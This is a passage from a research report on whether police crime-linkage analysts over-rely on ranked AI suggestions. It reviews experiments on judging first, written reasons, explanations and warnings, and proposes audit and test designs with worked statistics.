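People who judged first were much more accurate until they saw the AI's view. Then most of their advantage disappeared, and the remaining difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Few fully adopted the wrong answer, but many more ended up at "medium", halfway between the evidence and the AI's view.

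A linkage analyst could likewise change "unlikely" to "realistic possibility" after seeing a high score. A count of accepted links might miss this influence, because the analyst has moved towards the suggested link without fully accepting it.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI was wrong, people who had not yet seen the AI's view rated the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. But once the AI's view was on screen, only about 30% of people in each group judged all three misleading cases correctly.

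Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first and use the AI as a second opinion, with someone else settling disagreements. Their results support bringing in someone else as much as judging first, because an early judgement is of little use if the person can quietly revise it to match the AI's output.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestion. In one, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

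The analysis included 199 people recruited online. Their task was to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and choose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
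| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better still on the same questions, so the designs removed only part of the harm caused by the AI's errors.

The forcing designs also barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that when its suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. People using the forcing designs caught more of the AI's mistakes but seem to have benefited less from its correct answers. That could still be worthwhile in crime linkage if accepting a false link does more harm than missing a true one, but often it does not.

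The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment did not show that answering first worked better than waiting 30 seconds. Perhaps the extra time itself helped, because people used it to think about the question themselves.

### The closest test of written reasons

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested something much closer to the analysts' duty. Students in a US data science course each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound and four flawed. The flaws were an invented theory with fake references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

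The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Clicks only | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones. This is hard to explain if people only write reasons to fit decisions they have already made. These students were also better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just warier. The average rates give a $d'$ (the measure of how well people tell true from false in the face-matching experiment) of about 0.5 for clicks and 1.3 for written reasons. If the students had only become stricter, accepting just 41% of flawed suggestions would have meant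 accepting only about 60% of sound ones.

Making separate decisions didn't seem to help on its own. In a third group, which could accept the whole batch at once, 32% did so, almost the same as the 31% who clicked "accept" eight times. This suggests that a button beside each row in LATIS would do little unless the analyst also had to write something.

The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", or repeated the AI's description of the benefits. Some rejected suggestions without noticing what was wrong with them. Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it contradicted or didn't fit their argument, which would have been a poor reason to reject a real theory.

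Both accounts were probably partly right. Having to write changed many decisions, but the text did not reliably show how carefully a student had thought. A reviewer of linkage records would have the same difficulty, because "different behaviour" might summarise an hour's reading or be the quickest way to fill in the box.

It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds over the eight suggestions, compared with 121 for those who only clicked. The extra time, about 22 seconds per suggestion, may have mattered more than the writing, as with the 30-second wait. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that the hint explains the whole effect, because students didn't become more suspicious of the sound suggestions.

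Having to give reasons may also help experts more than novices. Students who recognised the fake theory often did so because they knew the subject. A SCAS analyst who has read hundreds of rape case files has a good chance of noticing that a "match" rests on something most offenders do. A local analyst might confidently give a wrong reason, like the professional in the burglary experiment who dismissed distance. Writing reasons could then lead the analyst to overrule a correct ranking.

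### Applying this to a ranked list

A unit that wants written reasons has to decide when analysts write them, which crimes the reasons cover and who reads them. There is no direct evidence from crime linkage on any of these choices.

An analyst can write only some of their reasons before seeing the ranked list, because they can't explain a link to a crime they haven't yet found. Before running the search, they can record which of the index offender's behaviours seem distinctive. They could also open the candidates' files in random order and judge each one before seeing its rank and score. This second method is closer to what Agudo and colleagues tested, but it would require reading many more files.

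There is decent evidence that judging first helps until the score appears, but only weak evidence that it helps afterwards. The software should therefore keep the first judgement, and the analyst should explain any change to it. A change can be sensible, since the model may have detected a pattern that the analyst missed. But changing a judgement because the score was higher than expected is different from changing it after rereading the statement and finding the same phrase.

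A rule could require written reasons only for accepted links, or for rejected ones too. Tao and colleagues required reasons for both accepting and rejecting suggestions, and did not test a group that explained only its acceptances. Requiring reasons only for accepted links would make rejection easier, which could reduce false links but also lead analysts to miss true ones. In the writing class, accepting and rejecting took similar effort, which may partly explain why students kept the sound suggestions.

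Their result may also overstate the benefit for analysts. Half of the suggestions shown to the students were sound, and without the writing requirement the students accepted most of them. Nearly all the suggested links on a linkage list are false, and analysts presumably reject most of them already. Written reasons would mainly help with the few convincing false links near the top and with true links that an analyst might dismiss too quickly, but not with crimes that the analyst never looked at.

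None of these experiments compared written reasons that someone will read with the same reasons merely filed. The students' answers were anonymous and ungraded, so writing can help even when nobody will judge the result. But the students did expect a class discussion afterwards, and Tao and colleagues think that grading might have made them try harder. In the cockpit research, feeling accountable was associated with fewer errors, but imposing accountability on professional pilots had no measurable effect.

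Lerner and Tetlock's finding about audiences suggests that analysts should not know in advance which answer any reviewer favours, because they may then write what the reviewer wants to hear. It would probably also help for the reviewer to read the case file independently. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member made no difference, but that person watched the same screen as the first and had arithmetic to do at the same time.

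Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. The students in Tao and colleagues' study wrote only eight reasons each, and some were already writing "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion. In the forecasting tournament, which lasted much longer, people held accountable for their reasoning fell further behind those held accountable for their accuracy as the months went on.

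## Does telling analysts how the tool works and fails reduce over-reliance?

Besides written reasons, Zhan and colleagues want openness about the tool's limits. In crime linkage, that can mean at least three things:

- explaining one score, as LATIS does with its coloured cells
- stating how often the tool is wrong in general
- letting outsiders test the model

Outside testing happens away from the analyst's screen, but without it a unit has only the developers' own figures to put in a warning. (UNICRI's *Decoding Transparency* (2026), a United Nations report on police AI, uses "transparency" for something else, telling the public which systems a force uses and under what rules. That may build public trust, but it doesn't help an analyst judge a link.)

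In experiments, explanations have often made people accept more advice, including wrong advice. Warnings have made people check more, but there is little sign that they then make better decisions. Telling people how a tool works and fails seems to help most when it gives them something they can check against the case itself. None of these experiments tested linkage analysts.

### What the five colours leave out

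The strength of a colour in LATIS shows how much a feature contributed to the score, but "contributed" can mean different things. In a logistic regression, one way to measure a feature's contribution is to multiply its value by its weight. Another is to compare the pair with an average pair first:

$$\text{contribution of feature } j = b_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Here $b_j$ is the weight, $x_j$ is the pair's value and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average value. The invented model from earlier has weights of +8 for similarity, −0.01 per kilometre and −0.001 per day. In this example, two crimes have a similarity of 0.5 and are 10 km and 30 days apart. We assume an average pair has a similarity of 0.2 and is 200 km and 2,000 days apart.

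| Feature | Value × weight | Compared with an average pair |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural similarity | +4.00 | +2.40 |
| Distance | −0.10 | +1.90 |
| Elapsed time | −0.03 | +1.97 |

Behaviour seems to explain the whole score under the first method, but under the second, closeness in place and closeness in time together matter more than behaviour. Both calculations are correct, but they would colour the row differently. Woodhams and colleagues say the colour shows a feature's relative contribution but don't give the formula. The analysts' training workshop may have covered it.

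Whatever the formula, the colours leave out three things that an analyst needs to know.

A pale cell for MO similarity can mean that the offenders behaved differently or that nobody recorded what one of them did. Zhan and colleagues describe real crime databases as sparse and uneven across places and periods, so some crimes will look dissimilar mainly because little was recorded about them.

If the model uses Jaccard similarity, the cells would not show how uncertain a match is. Two crimes that share 3 of 4 recorded behaviours would look the same as two that share 30 of 40, because both pairs have a similarity of 0.75, but the second match is much more reliable.

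The colours show why one crime ranks above another, but they can't show whether the list contains any true link. The first row will have an explanation even when no true link exists.

The radar plot may eventually help a little with distinctiveness, because it puts each feature on a percentile scale based on the full dataset. But a high percentile can make a weak match look strong. In a database of 37,000 crimes, about 370 would be at or above the 99th percentile for similarity to the index offence.

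### Did explainability cost accuracy in the romance-fraud study?

A score can be poor even when it is explained well. Judd and colleagues compared 12 models for linking romance frauds, in which someone pretends to love the victim to get money. They measured the methods' performance and rated them against two of the police chiefs' principles, explainability and transparency.

The researchers had data on 361 frauds reported to the UK's national fraud centre, of which 61 were solved. The solved cases made 1,830 pairs, and just under 5% were linked. They trained the models on 80% of the pairs and tested them on the other 366, which included 18 linked pairs. They thought missing a link was worse than claiming a false one, so they chose the model that found the most links.

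The chosen model, KF-ROSE-SVM, combines three steps:

1. A filter looks at each linked pair in the training data and relabels it as unlinked if the pair most similar to it is unlinked. This is meant to remove noise.
2. Resampling creates artificial linked pairs, so that the model has more examples to learn from.
3. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates linked pairs from unlinked ones.

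This table compares it with the simplest logistic regression and XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees. The counts of false links are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Logistic regression | KF-ROSE-SVM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Adequate | Limited, or moderate with added explanations | Adequate |
| Transparency | Adequate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Links found (of 18) | 5 | 15 | 13 |
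| False links (of 348 unlinked pairs) | 43 | 190 | 156 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

(The paper's text gives 158 false links for the chosen model, but its results table shows 190. The 158 are the unlinked pairs that the model correctly rejected.)

By their own ratings, the researchers gave up some explainability to find more links when they chose the support vector machine. But the results don't show that explainability reduces accuracy. The support vector machine's AUC was at chance, slightly below the simple regression's. It found three times as many links as the regression partly because it flagged 56% of all pairs, while the regression flagged 13%. Flagging 56% of pairs at random would find about 10 of the 18 links. A fairer comparison would be how many links the regression would find if it flagged as many pairs, but the paper doesn't report this. XGBoost had a better AUC than either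 model, and the researchers rated its explainability "adequate".

Even these results are probably too favourable. The researchers tuned the models on the same 366 pairs they used for the final test. They also split the pairs at random, so the same fraud could appear in both training and test pairs. With only 18 links, chance could also easily change how the models rank.

The paper's own cost estimates make the case for the chosen model look even weaker. Judd and colleagues estimate that investigating a false link costs £1,040 and that missing a suspect costs victims £1,690. They credit the chosen model with saving £11,830 compared with the regression, but its 147 extra false links would cost about £153,000 to investigate. They acknowledge that their method is crude and leaves out emotional harm, which can be severe in these cases.

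To explain the chosen model, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much a feature matters by comparing predictions made with and without it. By this measure, the most important features were the total amount stolen and having a male suspect. The model ranked no better than chance, but an investigator might still find this explanation reasonable. On the 300 unsolved cases, the same model flagged 17,729 of 44,850 pairs (40%), and SHAP could produce a clear explanation for every flagged pair.

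Readers can spot these problems because Judd and colleagues published their methods and a full table of results, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test linkage tools. Judd and colleagues point out that private software, poor documentation or an unrecorded random seed can each prevent an outsider from reproducing a model. LATIS data is also sensitive, so outside testers would probably need security clearance and access to the secure site. The police chiefs' Covenant includes the principle of "Maximum Transparency by Default", in CENTRIC's wording, but Liberty complains that forces are still "marking their own homework".

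### What investigators asked for

The 12 investigators interviewed by Nowack and colleagues mostly wanted explanations of individual outputs. Besides a clear warning when the tool was unsure, they asked for:

- a summary report justifying the tool's decisions
- the reasons for each score
- a confidence score beside the report, which the researchers suggest could be a number or a term from the probability yardstick

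The paper doesn't describe these investigators as linkage analysts, but the SCAS analysts had made a similar request.

Much of this was about building trust. According to the interviewers' notes on one investigator, justifying every decision would help build trust, and a confidence score might increase it. Those are sensible requests from someone deciding whether to use a tool, but it is less clear that more trust helps someone who already uses the tool and needs to notice its mistakes.

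Another investigator made a more promising request, for a short report with "a few key elements you can go back and review". Such a report could prompt the analyst to check the evidence, instead of only making the score seem more reasonable. The same investigator was willing to explain why they had changed an output, which could help a unit understand why analysts disagreed with the tool in at least some cases.

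### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

In the experiment most relevant to LATIS's coloured cells, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI model gave an overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the two separate verdicts behind it, one based on photos and one on the car's specifications. Some saw written explanations.

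| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 70% | 75% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 42% | 36% |
| Rejected wrong advice when the separate verdicts agreed | 38% | 25% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they disagreed | 46% | 47% |

Seeing two verdicts agree made people more willing to follow the advice, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Disagreement between the verdicts made almost no difference. The wrong advice came from only 16 car listings, so the exact figures may not hold for other cars.

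Written explanations had a milder effect. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40% to 38%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad.

Overall accuracy still rose, from 62% with the bare verdict to 67% with both additions. This is what one would expect when people follow a mostly correct adviser more often. If $s$ is the share of suggestions that are right, $a$ is how often people accept those and $r$ is how often they reject wrong ones, then

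$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,r$$

Between those two groups, $a$ rose from 67.8% to 77.4% and $r$ fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. With $s$ at 75%, this change improves accuracy. But if only 1 suggestion in 20 were right, as on a list of 20 crimes with one true link, the same change would reduce accuracy from 45% to 37.5%. Specialist analysts presumably reject far more wrong suggestions than these car buyers did. Still, an explanation that makes people more likely to accept suggestions can help when the tool is usually right and do harm when it is usually wrong.

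In LATIS, unlike in the car experiment, similar behaviour and a short distance are stronger evidence together than either is alone. But the score already includes both, so an analyst who sees several strong colours and becomes even more confident is counting the same evidence twice. One analyst in the LATIS study said the bars beside the scores made likely links "jump out". This helps if the link is real, but a false link with the same score would stand out just as much.

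There is also one experiment with police. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 members of the public on a tool that predicted crime hotspots. Participants saw no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one or a mixture of the two. The mixed version increased the officers' trust without improving their decisions, and no version helped either group trust the tool appropriately. With only about three officers per version, the result for police is little more than anecdotal, but the result for the public is more solid.

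### Do warnings work any better?

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people, mostly psychology students. For each of two jobs, participants had to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated them. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover the errors only by opening the applicants' details.

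One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking all relevant information was essential. Another read that EU law made them responsible for checking the dashboard's assessment and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group got only basic instructions.

| | Control | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
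| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People warned about errors opened nearly twice as many detail pages for the first job. They did not choose significantly better applicants for either job, but they thought they had decided better. In a police unit, a warned analyst might therefore report a false link with more confidence after checking it.

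The control group already chose more than four of the five correctly, which left little room for improvement. People who checked more also tended to choose better, so the extra checking may improve choices in a harder task. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on checking or on choices. This result is closer to the weak results for professional pilots in the previous section than to the strong ones for students who had to write a reason for every decision. Expecting questions at the end is perhaps too vague to change how people work.

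The researchers also varied the display, showing half of the participants one matching score for each applicant and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well, although *Check the box!* recommends less condensed data as a way to improve decisions.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a larger experiment with only slightly more encouraging results. It tested 400 people on logic problems and on estimating numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't help people rely on the advice only when they should. A warning that made analysts reject true links as well as false ones would replace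 commission errors with omission errors. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the advice badly.

Repetition may weaken a warning further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, notes that AI systems tend to repeat the same wording in many kinds of answers, and argues that fixed warnings may protect people poorly in high-stakes settings. An analyst who sees "This tool can make mistakes" above every list will probably stop reading it within a week.

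### When openness has helped

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes between helping people weigh the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the system. Most of the disappointing results above come from attempts to help people understand the system. Mishra and colleagues suggest their own results were disappointing because the displays described how the AI reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. They cite Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who argue that explanations are useful mainly when they let a person verify the answer.

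Other results fit this idea. In one experiment in the *Hallucinations* review, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers were associated with less over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was wrong, and people questioned the AI more when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

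That last finding seems to contradict the car experiment, where visible disagreement changed nothing. But the car buyers had no hint that disagreement might be a warning, and in that experiment it wasn't one. Mishra and colleagues also cite studies in which people were better at judging advice after seeing how likely it was to be correct in the particular case. Such estimates help only if they are accurate, so LATIS would need calibrated scores first.

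For a linkage list, the most promising explanation is therefore one that links to the evidence. A strong MO cell could open the passages in both case files that led an indexer to code the shared behaviours. The analyst could then see that one man "asked for directions" by stopping his car beside a woman, while the other had asked a receptionist. The behavioural matrix shows that both crimes have the same code, but not the words behind it.

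Experiencing a tool's errors may also reduce over-reliance more than reading about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies of process control in which people who had encountered a system's mistakes during training relied on it less afterwards. An analyst could learn more from working through one solved case in which the tool ranked a false link first than from reading a page of percentages.

### A statement of limits for a ranked list

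A warning for analysts should be short, specific to ranked lists and tied to something they can do. The following is a draft for a tool like LATIS, based on what developers have published so far:

> **Limits of this list** (model version ___, last reviewed ___). The list always has a top row, even if the database contains no linked crime. In one set of 1,165 solved cases, nine out of ten had no known link to another case in the set. Use the score to decide what to read first, but do not report 0.74 as a 74% chance. The colours show what affected the score, not what is missing from the file, so treat a blank as "not known" until you have read the file. A true link can rank very low if the offender travelled, stopped for years or changed his behaviour, so search separately for the rarest behaviour before you record "no link found". Before you report a link, look in both files for a fact that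 would rule it out.

The draft leaves out most of the error rates from the tests on recent cases because they are for the Siamese network, not LATIS. It also leaves out the University of Leicester figure of 95 linked pairs in the top 100, since an analyst could easily take it to mean that their own top row is 95% likely to be right. Lines 3 and 5 send analysts back to the files because Bennell and colleagues questioned in 2012 whether the coded data are reliable and true.

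The full statement would fit best in training and on a help page. On the list, a warning that changes with the search would be harder to ignore. The software could count the behaviours coded for each crime and flag crimes with unusually few. It could also compare the top score with the usual top score for offences that have no known link: "Highest score on this list: 0.58. Typical highest score when there is no known link: 0.61." That would give an analyst good reason to doubt the first result before opening its file. SCAS could calculate the typical score from its own solved cases, but nobody has published it.

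## How can a police unit test whether its analysts rely too much on the list?

A unit can tell whether its safeguards work only by counting mistakes, and to count them it has to know which suggestions were right. In live work it often doesn't know, so the best evidence would come from a test on solved cases, supplemented by logs and audits of everyday work.

### Why the agreement rate misleads

The easiest measure is how often analysts accept the tool's suggestions, but *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them right, and an analyst accepts 70. The analyst may have accepted all 70 right suggestions, or only 40 of them and all 30 wrong ones.

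| How the analyst chose | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| At random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| As badly as possible | 40 | 30 | 40 |

The agreement rate is 70% in every row. The analyst who chose at random would have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given 70 correct decisions.

Overall accuracy is also misleading for a ranked list, because nearly all the suggestions are wrong. If a list of 20 crimes contains one true link, an analyst who rejects all 20 is right 95% of the time but misses that link. A low agreement rate doesn't show that an analyst is independent either. An analyst who always reports only the first crime on the list rejects 95% of the suggestions but follows the ranking completely.

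*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the AI was right. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so there is little to compare specialists against.

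### What to count

For a ranked list, a unit should count three errors separately:

- false links accepted, as a share of the lists with a convincing unrelated crime near the top
- true links rejected, as a share of the true links the analyst looked at
- true links never reached, as a share of all the true links in the database

The last figure depends on the model as well as the analyst, so a fair way to assess the analyst is to ask whether they also searched by hand.

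Combining the errors into one score can hide over-reliance. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised Mishra and colleagues' combined measure of good reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people became no better at rejecting wrong advice.

These counts still don't show whether the list caused an error. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people judge a case, see the advice and then judge again. They look only at cases where the person and the tool disagreed at first and one of them was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes:

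| First judgement | Tool | Person keeps their judgement | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Two measures come from this table, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

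$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{over-reliance}}$$

Suppose an analyst is wrong at first about 10 crimes that the tool gets right, and switches to the tool's answer for 6 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 60%. They are right at first about 40 crimes that the tool gets wrong, but switch to the tool's answer for 4, so their relative self-reliance is 90%. Someone who always followed the tool would score 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance. To use these measures, a unit must decide beforehand which positions on the list count as a "linked" answer from the tool, such as the first five rows.

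The measures leave out cases where the analyst and the tool are both wrong, because the advice can't have changed the analyst's mind. This excludes some of the worst omissions, where the tool ranks a true link very low and the analyst doesn't think of it either. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that in many real decisions people don't make a separate judgement first, and that those who do may cling to their first answer. In crime linkage, judging first would mean reading every file before seeing the ranking, so the test couldn't show how the ranking affects which files analysts open. The two measures are better suited to a short exercise with a few candidates than to a full test.

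### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong places?

An analyst can follow the tool too often, or follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two errors.

Suppose an analyst's initial judgement differs from a tool's suggestion for 100 crimes. The suggestion is correct for 40 and the analyst's judgement for 60, and the files contain enough evidence to settle every case. An ideal analyst would follow the tool in those 40 cases and get all 100 right. This analyst follows it in 60 cases, but its suggestion is correct in only 30 of them. The analyst is also right in 30 of the other 40 cases, which makes 60 correct decisions in total, the same number as if they had ignored the tool.

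An analyst who also followed the tool 60 times, but in the best possible cases, would get 80 right. So of the 40 correct decisions the real analyst lost, 20 were lost by following the tool too often (*reliance loss*) and 20 by following it in the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain from combining the person and the tool, which here is also 40, so both losses are 0.5.

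These two problems need different remedies. Telling analysts how often the tool is right might help those who trust it too much in general. Analysts who already know that but follow it in the wrong cases may need more time, a better display or a step that makes them think first. The same method can also give a missed link more weight than a false one.

### A test on solved cases

Radiologists have a similar problem, because software marks suspicious areas on a scan and the doctor decides what they are. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, generally recommends comparing doctors' readings with and without the software, on cases where the answer is known. A linkage unit could use much the same design, with four conditions:

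| Condition | What the analyst gets | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No list | The usual database searches | Errors that analysts make anyway |
| Usual list | The model's list, with a true link near the top | True links rejected |
| Link moved down | A convincing unrelated crime at the top and the true link far below | False links accepted, and stopping too early |
| Link removed | No linked crime anywhere in the database | Links reported because some crime has to come first |

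Analysts would then take turns, so that each one works on each series once:

| | Series A | Series B | Series C | Series D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | No list | Usual list | Moved down | Removed |
| Analyst 2 | Usual list | Moved down | Removed | No list |
| Analyst 3 | Moved down | Removed | No list | Usual list |
| Analyst 4 | Removed | No list | Usual list | Moved down |

In this arrangement, called a Latin square, every series appears in every condition, so one very hard series can't make just one condition look bad. Analysts should also get the series in different orders, unlike in the LATIS study, so that the unit can separate the effect of practice from differences between the series.

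Alternatively, each analyst could do every case twice, with and without the list, which gives more data per case. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between the two readings so that people forget the first. But an analyst may remember an unusual rape case for much longer than a radiologist remembers one scan among hundreds, so the Latin square seems safer.

If someone moves a link down the list by hand, the coloured cells may no longer fit the scores, and a careful analyst will notice. It would be better to choose series that the model actually ranked badly, or to use a real list from an older version of the model. The links that a model ranks low are often hard for people too, which is another reason to include the condition with no list.

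The FDA advises against choosing test cases by how the software performed on them, because this distorts the estimate of how much the software helps. A linkage unit does need some cases chosen because the tool got them wrong, to see what analysts do when that happens. But it should estimate the tool's overall benefit from a separate set of cases, chosen without regard to how the tool performed on them.

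### Hiding the answer

The records of a solved case can reveal the link, for example through the convicted man's name, a DNA match or an old report from the unit itself. Analysts would need a copy of the database from before anyone found the link, and case files without the later entries. They couldn't use their live databases freely, because one search on a suspect's name might reveal it. A colleague could look things up for them and pass on only what the police knew at the time.

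The test cases also have to be new to the model. Zhan and colleagues had 22,282 offences from 1990 to 2021, of which 12,625 were solved, but any used to train a model are unsuitable for testing it. Their newer solved cases included only 68 linked pairs, and a unit with so few should avoid reusing them too often. The FDA suggests a small fixed limit on how often anyone can use a case for testing, and a log of everyone who has had access to it.

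The analyst, the person running the session and the person marking the answers shouldn't know which condition a list belongs to, though they will all know when there is no list. Analysts also shouldn't know how many lists contain a true link. If half the lists contain one, analysts may start to expect a link and search differently from usual, which the FDA calls context bias. But if only one list in ten contains a link, as in the recent solved cases, only about six of 60 lists will have one.

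A unit can avoid this problem by hiding test cases in everyday work, as the researchers did with the fingerprint lists. Airport software routinely inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and immediately afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas sends its own examiners mock cases that look like real ones. Some fingerprint laboratories also use blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded.

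The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit guidance on AI, suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. The guidance cites the UK GDPR, not the separate rules for police data, but the method isn't specific to either. A linkage unit would have to stop the analyst's report on a test case from reaching a detective.

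The "known" answers can also be wrong. A man convicted of a single rape may have committed an unsolved one that also appears on the list, and an analyst who correctly links the two would be marked wrong. The unit can reduce this risk by listing only crimes whose offenders are known. If several analysts independently report the same "false" link, someone should check it before counting it as an error.

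### Using real victims' records

The LATIS researchers had approval from a university ethics committee, and the analysts agreed to take part. Getting consent from the victims is harder. They gave their statements so that police could catch the man who attacked them, not to test software, and a letter asking for their consent years later could be very upsetting.

There is still a good case for using the files without asking. A tool that misleads analysts can leave an offender free to attack someone else, and SCAS analysts already read such files for their work. But this justifies using only as many files as the test needs. Practice runs can use invented cases, and the real files should stay on the secure site, with names and addresses removed wherever the task allows.

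The unit also has to decide in advance what to do if an analyst notices a real link that everyone had missed, or evidence that the wrong person is in prison. Investigators need to hear about either straight away, even if that ruins the test.

Analysts also deserve some protection. Every extra case exposes them to more accounts of sexual violence, and LATIS was partly meant to reduce that exposure. If managers use the results in appraisals, analysts will probably be far more careful during the test than in their ordinary work.

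### How many trials are enough?

Suppose analysts work through 60 lists that each have a convincing unrelated crime at the top, and nobody reports any of them as a link. The upper 95% confidence limit for the true error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

So a perfect result in 60 trials is still compatible with analysts accepting about 1 in 20 of these false links. (A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

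Even that is too optimistic if six analysts did ten trials each, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. A common correction divides the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if an analyst's result on one list doesn't help predict their results on the others, and 1 if each analyst always makes the mistake or never does.

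| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

If no analyst makes an error, the test can't show which row applies, because everyone has the same result. If all six analysts see the same ten lists, the test covers only ten false links, and those may be unusually easy to reject. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that allow for differences between readers and between cases.

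At the pace of the LATIS study, 60 trials would take 75 to 120 hours. Analysts would need to complete 299 independent trials without error to lower the upper limit on the error rate to 1%, which would take roughly 370 to 600 hours.

Comparing error rates with and without the list takes even more trials. If analysts report a false link in 10% of cases without the list and 25% with it, the unit would need about 100 independent trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small unit could therefore rule out a very large problem in a few weeks, but not a moderate one.

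A police unit might do better to run a few test cases every month and add up the results. This would also show whether analysts check less as they get used to the tool, which Raees and Papangelis say researchers have rarely studied.

### What logs and audits can add

Logs cover far more decisions than any test, but usually without a right answer to compare them with.

**Rank of accepted links.** If nearly all the reported links come from the top three rows, analysts may be deferring to the order, or the model may be ranking true links well. A test on solved cases would help tell these apart. Suppose that in the test, 60% of the true links on the first page were in the top three rows, but in live work, 90% of the links analysts report come from those rows. That gap would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove over-reliance, because live cases may differ from solved ones.

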